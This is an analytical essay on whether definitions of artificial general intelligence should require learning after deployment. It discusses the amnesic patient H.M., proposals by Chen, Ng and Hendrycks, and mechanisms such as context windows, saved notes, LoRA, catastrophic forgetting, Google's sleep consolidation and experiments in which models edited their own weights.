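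There is some evidence that developers train their models for tests. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new practice environments, and suggested that these teams take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on, perhaps without meaning to. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and contrasted them with a second student who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Both he and Patel expected the second student to have the better career.

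In December Patel described a supply chain of companies that build environments for teaching models to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. He also quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that developers pay doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and example answers. Patel takes this as a sign that developers don't expect their models to learn on the job soon, since otherwise the preparation would be pointless. That inference is weak, because a company that expects a breakthrough in two years still has products to sell now and may not know which approach will succeed.

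The argument supports tests of plasticity. It also supports tests of sample efficiency, because an examiner must know how long each student practised to see why the second is impressive. It does not support tests of retention, because the examiner could assess both plasticity and sample efficiency in one afternoon.

A defender of broad-skill definitions can accept nearly all of this argument and change the test instead. The examiner could keep the questions secret, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, or draw tasks at random from a range too wide to prepare for. The examiner could also use open problems in mathematics, since a company can't buy training data containing an answer that nobody knows. The failures should still be counted: Leech and colleagues compare OpenAI's 372 results with the about 4,000 major open problems it had given the model. Developers can prepare for tests of learning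 too, for example by having a model practise thousands of unfamiliar games before it is tested on the examiner's games. So the argument shows that evidence of generality must come from tasks the developers didn't prepare for, whether or not the definition requires learning.

### The comparison with other species

A final argument is based on what made human intelligence seem general. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, largely by instinct. People build both, as well as bridges and space probes, although evolution did not prepare them for any of these in particular. Chimpanzees, close relatives of humans with brains about a third the size, learn far fewer kinds of thing. If "general" refers to the difference between people and chimpanzees, and that difference is the ability to learn new domains, then an artificial general intelligence must have that ability too. Hassabis relies on a similar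 idea when he defends the claim that human intelligence is general by pointing to what a brain could learn.

But the term "AGI" arose as a reaction to narrow programs like Deep Blue, as Mitchell and Sutskever both say, so "general" may instead be meant to contrast with having only one skill. A system with a fixed set of ten thousand skills is not narrow in that sense, even if it learns less than a chimpanzee does.

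The comparison also supports requiring range more than it supports requiring speed. Our ancestors had brains much like ours for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a space probe, and the engineers who built one depended on what earlier generations had written down. This supports plasticity across many domains, but it supports retention only for people as a group, and much of that retention was in books. People need sample efficiency because they must learn a trade within a working life, but a machine could have more time or many copies. A machine that took three hundred corrections to learn each new filing rule, and could eventually learn law, carpentry and orbital mechanics just as slowly, would be on the human side of the comparison.

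## Reasons to leave the requirement out

People can lose most of their ability to keep new knowledge and still do well on an intelligence test. If they still count as generally intelligent, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

### A patient who could not keep new memories

In 1953 a Connecticut surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from the brain of a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. The patient, known to researchers as H.M., had far fewer seizures afterwards, but from then on he forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened. He had severe anterograde amnesia, an inability to form lasting new memories of facts and events. During a stay at a research clinic in 1966, he rang for the night nurse on three nights to ask where he was and how he had got there.

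H.M.'s IQ rose from 104 shortly before the operation to 112 two years after it and 118 in 1962, according to *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968). Milner and her colleagues think the first rise may have come from his having fewer seizures, which had interrupted a two-hour testing session as often as 12 times before the surgery. He also understood complicated sentences and jokes that depended on double meanings. On a separate memory scale in 1962, however, he scored 64, which they call "grossly abnormal".

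A definition that requires a system to keep what it learns would apparently exclude H.M., a patient who lost most of his ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery. Few people would say he lacked general intelligence, so the requirement looks wrong. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, David Duffy compares language models to patients with neurological deficits, including Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. He doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence.

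But H.M. could still learn in several ways. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) describes tests of his short-term memory and of mirror drawing, in which he traced a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. Milner and colleagues add observations from his daily life.

| What he encountered | At the time | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A three-digit number | Kept it in mind for as long as 15 minutes by rehearsing it | Lost it once his attention turned to something else |
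| Mirror drawing | Learned the skill in ten trials | Kept the skill over three days but had no memory of practising |
| A sheltered job | Did simple, repetitive work | Could not describe the job after six months |
| The layout of his home | Not recorded | Drew an accurate floor plan after eight years there |

He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Hendrycks and colleagues use to measure adaptation. In 1962 he completed all six stages in 84 cards, changing his sorting rule each time the examiner's responses showed that the old one no longer worked. He made unusually few errors from sticking with an old rule, and Milner and colleagues think his amnesia probably helped because he quickly forgot it. Afterwards, he thought he had used the same rule throughout.

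H.M. was therefore close to a session-only learner for most facts and events, and he slowly learned things that stayed the same around him for years, so he was never a fixed-skill system. His case is good evidence against requiring people or machines to retain new facts after one exposure, but it gives no reason to drop a requirement for plasticity. It is imperfect evidence even against requiring retention, because Squire says that his impairment was "not absolute" and that he acquired significant new knowledge.

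H.M.'s high IQ also can't show whether long-term memory is part of general intelligence. An intelligence test takes place in one sitting and depends heavily on what the person already knows or can work out there, so it misses much of the damage to long-term memory. The examiners needed another scale to measure that damage. His IQ does show that he kept his other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues include long-term memory in general intelligence and would count him as missing a part of it.

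His employment is a better guide for someone who cares about economic value. At the rehabilitation centre, a typical task was mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames for display. An employer who saw only his IQ would have expected him to manage much harder work.

A defender of the requirement could also treat injury as a special case. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes the essence of intelligence from abilities that normally follow from it, such as mathematics and language. Brain damage can block such an ability without removing the underlying intelligence. Feser doesn't discuss retention, but the defender could say that H.M.'s surgery blocked it, whereas a machine built without retention has no blocked ability, so H.M. is a poor model for machines. But this argument would make the definition hard to apply, because an examiner can observe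 that an ability is missing but not whether some underlying intelligence would otherwise have produced it.

### Judging a system by what it can do

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that AI already has human-level intelligence. The four work in philosophy, linguistics, and computer and data science at the University of California San Diego. They start from the idea of a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted by Feser. Such a system needs breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains).

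They propose to judge machines as we judge other people. According to Daily Nous, they point out that nobody looks inside another person's head to verify understanding, since we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level includes a gold-medal performance at an academic olympiad and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields.
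- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people make.

Chen and his co-authors say that the leading models had reached the first two levels. Johnson's descriptions of those levels do not include learning a new job.

They discuss the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need enormous amounts of data. Elisa Freschi, a reader on Daily Nous, quotes their answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain strength is as good a player as one who took one year. They conclude that a difference in learning efficiency doesn't necessarily mean a difference in intelligence. Johnson reports that they treat speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence rather than as defining qualities. They also list "instant learning" among the demands that exceed what we require of individual people.

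The chess comparison is a good reason to ignore how many books a model read in training, but a less convincing reason to ignore how fast it learns after deployment. Suppose the chess authorities changed how knights move, and each master relearned the game at their original pace. The two would no longer be equally good, and the faster learner might be far ahead for years. The example also compares two people's skill at one game, while the dispute is about whether *general* intelligence includes learning other things. Instead of "instant learning", a definition could require learning at the human rate, which in the filing room means three corrections.

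Freschi objects that the gap between a child's experience and a model's is too large for this answer. She thinks the simplest explanation is that a baby can recognize a pattern, while a language model relies on the amount of data. She may be right about how each one learns, but Chen and his co-authors could agree and still say that only the finished abilities count.

Daniel Story raises a stronger objection in another comment on the same blog. He notes that they define AGI by the tasks humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to require bodily skills, although some human cognitive tasks involve movement. Learning raises a similar problem. Taking over an unfamiliar filing room is a cognitive task that people can do, so their definition should include it unless there is a reason to leave it out. The word "almost" allows a system to fail that task and qualify as AGI anyway, but learning still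 counts as one task among many.

Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, argues for judging competence by reliable performance of real work. Researchers have repeatedly built artificial tasks from their intuitions about intelligence, and he thinks this approach has a poor record. He would instead borrow methods from data scientists who have to show a bank or an insurer that a system is safe to use. In one example, developers would train a system only on material published before the white paper that introduced Bitcoin, then test whether it could produce equivalent research. In another, the system would process documents in a simulated office, using a job manual whose rules occasionally conflict, and examiners would check whether it asks for more information or refers the case to a manager.

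A system could pass both tests without improving with experience. That makes them attractive for settling a forecast, because nobody has to teach the system anything or retest it a week later. Hawkins expects simulated worlds in which a system learns as examiners test it to be essential for understanding what kind of design could lead to AGI, but he wants tests of practical work for the systems that companies are building now.

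Critics reply that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people. The pigeons could do this even with photographs they had never seen, but that doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about anything else. The paper also describes a study in which language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as people did. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people often withheld judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a related point with the example of a shopper who can recognize fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully after hearing that many people have been making imitation fruit.

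These are good reasons to use more varied tests and to consider how developers prepared a system. They don't show that the definition must include learning, because a test of learning is also a test of behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue separately for including it on the grounds that the term originally emphasized adaptability and transfer to new situations, and that people who declare AGI achieved have weakened it. The history partly supports them, although the term's early users were also reacting to programs with only one skill.

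A definition of AGI based only on results is compatible with a test of learning, as is Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities instead of processes. In *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Briggs quotes the investment firm Sequoia's definition: "AGI is the ability to figure things out." Sequoia adds that how this happens matters less than that it happens. But its description of figuring things out includes forming hypotheses, testing them, hitting dead ends and changing course, all of which require some plasticity.

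### Whether the tasks already include learning

A separate requirement may be unnecessary if a machine can't do the work it is tested on without learning. The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a test of this kind in January 2026, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. His Turing-AGI Test is meant to replace Turing's conversation game. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance, and the machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

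In Ng's example, the candidate trains as a call-centre operator, then takes calls and receives continuing feedback. If a judge ran the test this way, all three properties could matter. The candidate has to change what it does in response to training, which tests plasticity. Because the training period is short, a machine that needs a hundred times as much instruction as the professional will do badly. The candidate must also retain what the trainer explained on earlier days, whether in memory or in notes saved on the computer.

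Ng's test gives the training period only as an example and lets the judge design any experience. One judge might choose a call centre with unusual refund rules. Another might ask for several days of ordinary bookkeeping, which a well-prepared machine could do without learning anything. The same system could fail with the first judge and pass with the second. Leaving the choice open makes it harder for developers to prepare, as Ng intends, but it also means a forecaster can't assume that the test will measure learning.

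A comment on the post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* proposes defining AGI as performing every computer task at the level of the median person who has had a month's training. The post's author replies that a machine should get the same training where it needs it, because no machine could have learned an organization's classified procedures beforehand. Equal training would limit how slowly a machine could learn and still qualify, so the definition would not need a separate score for sample efficiency.

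Whether a task list makes the requirement redundant depends on the pass mark. Suppose a share *L* of the tasks can't be done without a kind of learning that the system lacks, and the definition requires a share *m* of all the tasks. The system can score at most 1 − *L*, so the list excludes it only if:

*L* > 1 − *m*

If 20% of the tasks in a definition require rapid learning after deployment, a pass mark of 90% makes a separate requirement unnecessary, because a system must pass at least half of those tasks to qualify. At a pass mark of 75%, a system can fail all of them and still qualify. The requirement is completely redundant if a system must pass every task and at least one task tests this kind of learning.

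A definition that covers enough jobs with real training periods can do without a separate learning requirement, provided that someone has checked the pass mark. Adding one could count the same failure twice, because a system that can't learn would lose marks for a job such as call-centre work and again for learning. However, a separate requirement could prevent disputes over whether a particular task belongs on the list.

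### Adaptation by the developer

The firm with the filing room buys a service that will probably use a succession of models. The service may keep up with most changes, as in the earlier example of quarterly replacement, so it arguably adapts even though no individual model does. People also rely on others for new knowledge. A doctor, for example, prescribes a new drug because researchers tested it and somebody wrote guidance.

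However, the adapting system includes the developer's employees, who notice failures, decide which ones matter, collect examples and run the training. This shows that a company of people can learn, which we already knew. Similarly, the publisher of a road atlas prints a corrected edition every year, but that doesn't mean the atlas adapts to new roads. The doctor's case is different because the same doctor reads the guidance and changes the prescription.

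Retraining also works better for changes that many customers share, such as a new tax law, than for the company-specific skills that Patel emphasizes. The firm with the unusual filing rules may not let the developer see its leases. Even if the developer includes those rules in the retraining, employees might spend three months correcting the same mistake before the next model arrives.

The argument is more persuasive when the definition applies to a product line. A government that wants to know how much office work AI products can do each year may reasonably ignore whether a product improved by learning on the job or through an upgrade. The argument would also be stronger if people did less of the retraining. A system that noticed its own failures, gathered the data and trained its successor without help would be adapting, though it might still learn slowly.

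Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a different reason to think continual learning may be unnecessary. When Patel raised his example of the video editor in a February 2026 interview, Amodei suggested that the problem might not exist, because models generalize from what they learn in training. He conceded that training uses trillions of tokens, far more words than any person sees. But he said trained models with a context of a million tokens are very good at learning and adapting within it. He was more tentative in an interview with Ross Douthat the same month, calling himself a sceptic that continual learning is "necessarily needed" but adding "we don't know yet".

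Amodei was predicting what AI systems will need in order to do useful work, not proposing a definition. If he is right, a definition might omit learning that lasts beyond the session. His prediction wouldn't justify omitting plasticity, though, because it relies on models learning from what is in their context, and a system with fixed skills would not benefit from even a million tokens of corrections.

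### Danger and the cost of a late label

A demanding definition might also keep people from recognizing a dangerous system in time. The post on overly demanding definitions separates "strong AGI", which can do everything an average person can do on a computer, from "weak AGI", which reasons at a human level but may lack long-term memory or the ability to learn while in use. Its author thinks weak AGI is almost here and worries that people will keep saying "it's not AGI" until it is too late to respond. For example, a model that forgets every conversation could still help someone break into a hospital's computers. A government that had planned to act only when AGI arrived would delay its response because the model lacked long-term memory, even though the attack didn't require it.

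The usual reply is to set separate thresholds. A security agency can use a cybersecurity threshold like OpenAI's, and an economic ministry can measure how much paid work AI systems do. Each can act without waiting for a decision on whether a system is AGI. Loosening the definition of AGI would be a poor substitute, because a system can be dangerous without being general. For example, a program that only designs pathogens would not meet even a very lenient definition.

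These thresholds probably get much less attention than the word "AGI", which could concern someone worried about late warnings. But using the word early has costs as well. Ng says that hype about AGI has misled high-school students, who avoid fields they expect machines to take over, and chief executives deciding which projects to fund. Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that people who overestimate these systems may give them too much trust and authority. A commenter on the post about demanding definitions adds that people who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will think a weaker system with the same name has the same properties. The post's author replies that such warnings are usually about superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability.

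Learning after deployment could also be dangerous, since a system may change after its safety tests. In his interview with Douthat, Amodei raised the possibility of making AI systems safe by not having them learn continually, and of treaties that rule out some paths of development. Such a treaty would not need a learning-based definition of AGI, because it could restrict continual learning directly. That would also cover systems that learn continually but have only a few skills.

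The European Union's AI Act provides a legal precedent for making adaptation optional. Under its definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so the Act can cover a system whose weights never change as well as one that keeps learning in use. If the definition had required adaptiveness, a developer might have avoided the law by freezing a model's weights before release.

The Act, however, defines AI systems, not AGI. Its definition has to include narrow products, such as software that ranks job applicants, so its drafters did not have to decide what makes intelligence general. The precedent is more useful for wording a rule than for defining AGI. A law about very capable systems could mention learning after deployment without requiring it, then set extra duties for the systems that do learn.

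## Which kinds of learning after deployment could count

Suppose a firm corrects an AI filing assistant on Friday, and on Monday the assistant files a lease under the right street. The corrections may still be in its context window, the software around the model may have loaded a saved note, or Friday's work may have changed the model's weights. Anyone who requires learning after deployment has to decide which of these would count. The firm gets a correctly filed lease in every case, but the mechanisms differ in how long the learning lasts, what resources it uses and how it goes wrong.

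### Text in the context window

In-context learning relies on a process called attention. At each step the model calculates a list of numbers, *q*, from the text it is working on. Each earlier word *i* in the window has a list *k*ᵢ, which the model compares with *q*, and a list *v*ᵢ, which holds the information that the word contributes. Leaving out a scaling constant, the model then computes:

result = Σ *s*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ), summed over every earlier word *j*

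The shares *s*ᵢ add up to 1. If the window contains three corrections about leases, a new lease will match them well, so the corrections get large shares and the street rule enters the calculation. The model's weights, which determine how it computes *q*, *k* and *v*, stay the same throughout.

Learning from the context window usually needs the fewest examples, because one clear instruction can be enough. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, call it a highly efficient form of continual learning, though one limited to the session. The model compares each new word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Lee, McLeish and colleagues, in a separate paper with the same title, propose clearing the window periodically. Before each clearing, their model makes several passes over the recent text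 and stores what it extracts in a set of fast-changing weights.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the optimists' case that longer context windows will solve most of the problem. Employers often say that a new employee isn't worth the cost for the first six months, but a model could keep six months of work in its window. If an employee reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day, or about 40,000 tokens, that comes to 5 million tokens over 125 working days, about five times the size of GPT-6 Astra's window. Windows could reach that size in a few years, although the essay notes that video fills them much faster than text. A window that size would also contain every outdated instruction from those six months, and the model would have to work out which ones still applied.

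### Training on the problem at hand

A system can also change its weights for one problem and then restore them, which researchers call test-time training. Akyürek and colleagues, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), used it on Chollet's grid puzzles, each of which comes with a few solved examples. Their program hid one example, trained the model to predict it from the others, and repeated this for each example. It also rotated and flipped the grids to make more training data. The model then attempted the real question with the adjusted weights. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of a public set of the puzzles this way.

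In the filing room, the system would hide one of the three corrections, train on the other two until it could predict the hidden one, and then repeat this for each of the other two. This requires a small training run for every problem. With so few examples, the system may also learn a coincidental pattern. If all three leases are for buildings on streets that begin with M, it could learn a rule that works only for leases on such streets. The system retains nothing unless someone saves the adjusted weights, and if it saved them after every problem, it would face the same difficulties as any other system that keeps changing its weights.

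### Saved notes and stored documents

A harness with only a few saved notes can load all of them at the start of each session, but it has to search a large archive. In the usual method, a program divides the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a lease arrives, the program does the same with it, finds the passages with the closest lists and copies them into the window. The model then learns from them in context, as if someone had just typed them.

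Saved text can last indefinitely, but it's only useful if it is correct and the system finds it. If the new lease mentions only the building, a search might miss an exception filed under a client's name. Deciding what to write down is also a skill, and an experiment by Anthropic suggests that models have become much better at it. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a report in Hungarian, the company gave two of its models a folder for notes and had them play the video game *Pokémon Red* for about 10,000 steps.

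| | Sonnet 3.7 (older) | Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | 413, in 225 folders | 10 |
| Length of notes | Almost 1 million characters | About 43,000 characters |
| Badges won in the game | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 recorded nearly everything. Its notes soon went out of date, and at one point it spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down mainly what the screen wouldn't show it later, such as strategies it had tried and rules it had worked out. At roughly four characters to a token, loading all of Fable 5's notes would take about 11,000 tokens, while Sonnet 3.7's would take about 250,000. A system pays that cost again in every session that loads the notes. (The two models differ in many other ways, so better notes probably explain only part of the difference in badges.)

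A wrong note can be worse than no note. In a later part of the game, the player has to cross a cave from west to east. Claude had noted that a building at the western entrance was on the eastern side, so whenever it left the building, it treated the cave as already crossed. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. Anthropic then ran an offline review, which it calls dreaming, on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the exact log of the session and corrected the mistake. It then crossed the cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. Anthropic didn't have to change any weights, and it could see exactly what the model had learned wrongly.

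### Small modules added to the weights

Some knowledge is hard to put in a note, such as a feel for which clients will complain. Training can store it in the weights, and the cheapest common way is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a large table of weights, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* frozen and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

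If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. Training adjusts only the weights in *A* and *B*, so a supplier can run one large model for everybody and keep a small module for each customer. A full copy of a model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, while a module in the same proportion would take up about 0.2 gigabytes.

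The change lasts as long as the supplier keeps the module attached, and detaching the module undoes it completely. But ordinary training needs many examples, so after three corrections a module might contain little more than the answers for those three leases, or it might make the model file everything by street. Behrouz and colleagues point out that repeated updates can also damage the model's earlier abilities. The original weights are still there, but the model works with the sum *W* + *BA*, so a bad module can spoil tasks unrelated to leases.

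A model can learn more from a few examples if it uses them to write its own training material. In SEAL, the MIT method described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model trains on notes it has written. It also chooses how fast to learn and how many times to go through the notes, and the researchers train it to write notes that lead to a better model afterwards. SEAL reduces the outside information a system needs but requires more computation, because judging each set of notes means training on it. According to Behrouz and colleagues, the extra computation limits the method to a small number of sets, and using it repeatedly may cause forgetting.

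### Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity

Letting all the weights keep changing produces the most lasting learning. The best-known problem with this approach is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities when it trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in small networks that learned one set of sums and then lost it while learning another. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the problem is just as hard to avoid in modern language models.

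A toy network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how learning a new task can erase an old one. The old task requires *a* + *b* = 1, and the new task requires *a* = 0. Training on the old task from zero raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. Training on the new task then lowers *a* to 0 and leaves *b* alone, because *b* doesn't affect the new error. The sum is now 0.5, so the network has lost half of what it learned, even though *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 would satisfy both tasks. Alternating between the tasks would move the weights toward those values. One more round on the old task would bring them to 0.25 and 0.75, and further rounds would bring them steadily closer to 0 and 1.

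The toy network had enough capacity for both tasks, but its training reduced error only on the new one. Erden (2025) makes the same point in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* about large networks, which can learn several tasks well if they train on all of them together. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides remedies for forgetting into three groups.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, as in the alternating version of the toy network. Erden objects that the amount of material keeps growing. If a system learns one rule a week and each week takes one lesson on every rule it has, old and new, it will take 1,378 lessons in the first year and about 135,000 over ten years. That is nearly a hundred times as much work for ten times as many rules.

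Regularization makes important weights harder to change. The best-known version, which DeepMind published in 2017, is elastic weight consolidation. It trains the network to reduce

error on the new task + (*λ*/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ\*)²

Here *w*ᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* after the old task, *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and *λ* sets how strongly to protect the old task. The more tasks a network has to protect, the fewer weights it can change freely, so this method improves retention but reduces plasticity. The third remedy is to add new weights for new skills, which leaves the old weights unchanged but makes the network larger.

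Networks can also lose the ability to learn, even when they don't have to remember earlier tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks. In one series, each task was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. With standard training methods, the networks got worse at learning new tasks until they did no better than a very simple network. In an earlier version of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. An employee with this problem might still remember old filing rules but would learn each new one less well than the last.

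Dohare and colleagues prevented most of the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, which gave the network fresh units to learn with. Their results show that a system could pass a test of learning in its first week of deployment and fail the same test after several years. But their networks were much smaller than today's language models, so the results don't show how soon a model like Astra would become worse at learning.

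### Nested Learning and the sleep framework

Google Research has tried to reduce forgetting by letting parts of a model change at different speeds. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes an ordinary language model as having only two speeds: attention responds to every new word, while the layers that store knowledge from training don't change afterward. The experimental model Hope adds a chain of blocks that update at speeds between these two. One block might update every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, so new information can affect the faster block without immediately overwriting the slower one.

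Hope's published results give less evidence of retention than its design might suggest. The largest version had 1.3 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. It scored about 58 on a set of common-sense and language tests, against 57 for Google's earlier Titans design and 52 for a standard model, according to a chart in The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting*. These tests, and others on finding a detail in a long text, mostly measure what a model can do within one session. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer, told IBM's magazine that the results don't resolve the problem of forgetting, though they suggest that updating at several speeds can reduce it. He also warned that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, which would make it harder to trust.

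The sleep framework adds a schedule for moving information from the fast blocks to the slow ones. Behrouz and colleagues set out the method in their paper, and Google Research (2026) published a blog post about it on 27 October. While awake, the model takes in new material. During sleep it takes in none, and consolidates what it has learned:

1. The program works out the next update to a fast block but doesn't apply it yet.
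2. It adds a small low-rank module, much like LoRA's, to the slower block.
3. It trains only that module, until the model with the update and the module behaves like the model before the update.
4. It applies the update and clears the temporary modules in the fast block for reuse.

Old knowledge in the slow block should survive because the new information goes into new weights. In a second stage, also called dreaming, the model generates practice material from randomly mixed parts of its knowledge. The program keeps the most promising samples, trains separate copies of the model on them, and rewards the model for samples that lead to improvement. Unlike Anthropic's dreaming, this changes the weights.

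In one experiment, which resembles the filing room, a model learned to sort texts, including customers' questions to a bank, into categories that arrived a few at a time, and it had to keep recognizing the earlier ones. Hope with consolidation was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation and the other methods on all three sets of texts. In another experiment, a model learned to translate one unfamiliar language after another. It lost almost nothing on the earlier languages, while ordinary training and in-context learning both led to forgetting, according to Search Engine Journal. The sleep method scored 80% to SEAL's 72.5% on a set of grid puzzles, and 48.9% to SEAL's 46.7% on questions about a passage the model had just studied.

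These are the best results here for retention in the weights, but the models had only between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and the new facts came from prepared documents instead of conversations with users. Search Engine Journal adds that Google did not report how much computing a sleep cycle takes and that no outside group had replicated the work. The method also needs extra modules, which the researchers suggest building in from the start and switching on when needed, so a model that slept often enough might run out of them.

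Knowledge in the weights is also harder to correct. Search Engine Journal points out that a wrong fact is easy to fix before the model consolidates it, but removing one fact from the weights afterwards without damaging others is an open research problem. If a colleague gives the model the wrong filing rule on Friday and the model consolidates it over the weekend, deleting the rule from a file on Monday won't be enough to correct the mistake.

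### A model that edited its own weights

In November 2026 Fan, He and colleagues reported a more unusual method in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights, its graded answers on mathematics problems and a programming environment. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to write every change as code. In each session it could run itself up to 20 times to compare its edited version with the original. In the main set of sessions, the researchers' software also tested the edit once on problems hidden from the model, before the model decided whether to submit it.

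In the first eight of these sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it hadn't seen, with eight answers to each. The other two raised it by 4.0 and 0.5 points, but the 0.5-point gain was not statistically significant, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

Fan and colleagues say that over the eight sessions the model in use "only gets better". But each session began with the original weights, so the last edit replaced the earlier ones. The sessions show that a model can sometimes find a useful edit, but not yet that it can keep improving across sessions.

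The edits also seem to have corrected a fault more than they taught the model anything new. The original model often ran out of space before giving an answer, and on one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of space. Earlier the same month, researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit 0.016% of a small model's weights, raising its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Neither experiment resembles learning a new filing rule. The Rio Times reports that the MIT edit also stopped endless repetition, and that Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself.

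Model size mattered a great deal. The 2-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 made no edit. The 4-billion version made edits that left it unable to solve any of its test problems, and withdrew them. The 9-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The results come from a single model family, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November.

### Whether the change has to be in the weights

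Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and document search "capability contortions", meaning ways of using a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. A long context window uses working memory in place of long-term storage. They argue that this is inefficient, takes a lot of computation, and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a LoRA module that keeps adjusting as the system works.

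Their objection describes the systems of 2025 well, but much of it concerns computation and capacity, which can change. If a future context window could hold a year's work with little computation and the model used all of it well, it would be hard to say what the system still lacked. People use workarounds too, such as the card of filing rules in the employee's desk. The argument is more useful as advice to examiners. A workaround tends to fail where a real memory wouldn't, so an examiner can give a system more experience than its window can hold, or teach it something hard to write down.

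Erden goes further and calls the "learning" in "in-context learning" a misnomer, if learning requires an actual, permanent update of the system. He argues that models handle unfamiliar tasks by using patterns from their training data, not by learning the task itself. But a firm's arbitrary filing rule isn't in the training data. The general ability to follow corrections may well come from training, but if a model files leases by date before three corrections and by street after them, the corrections caused the change. Permanence is also an odd requirement, because people can forget what they have learned. It makes more sense to say that such a model has plasticity without retention than that it learned nothing.

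Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, similarly claim that a model's plasticity ends at deployment. They want future systems to distinguish passing information from information that should become part of their structure. That goal is sensible, but Fable 5 did something close to it with a folder of notes while playing *Pokémon Red*. It kept the rules it had worked out in its notes but left out its current position.

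Transformer describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. That is a fair description of training but a poor test for a definition of AGI. The 9-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 could no longer solve anything after it updated its weights, so changing the weights is not enough for learning. The filing example suggests that a model can also learn without changing its weights.

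The alternative is to ask only whether experience improves later behaviour, regardless of where the change is stored. Brockman took roughly this view when he called the choice between weights and a scratchpad a detail, and it fits Morris and colleagues' principle of judging capabilities instead of processes. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey of robotics from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes continual learning as "turning deployment experience into lasting capabilities", which also leaves open where the capabilities are stored.

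It is better to define learning by what a system can do afterward than by how it learns, because that definition will still make sense if developers invent a new mechanism. An examiner has to check who is doing the learning, since an employee who writes the system's notes has done part of the work. The examiner also has to use new documents and check that the system has kept its other skills. A definition that required changes to the weights would exclude a system that kept excellent notes and did the job perfectly, and a forecaster might be unable to apply it if the developer didn't disclose how the system worked.

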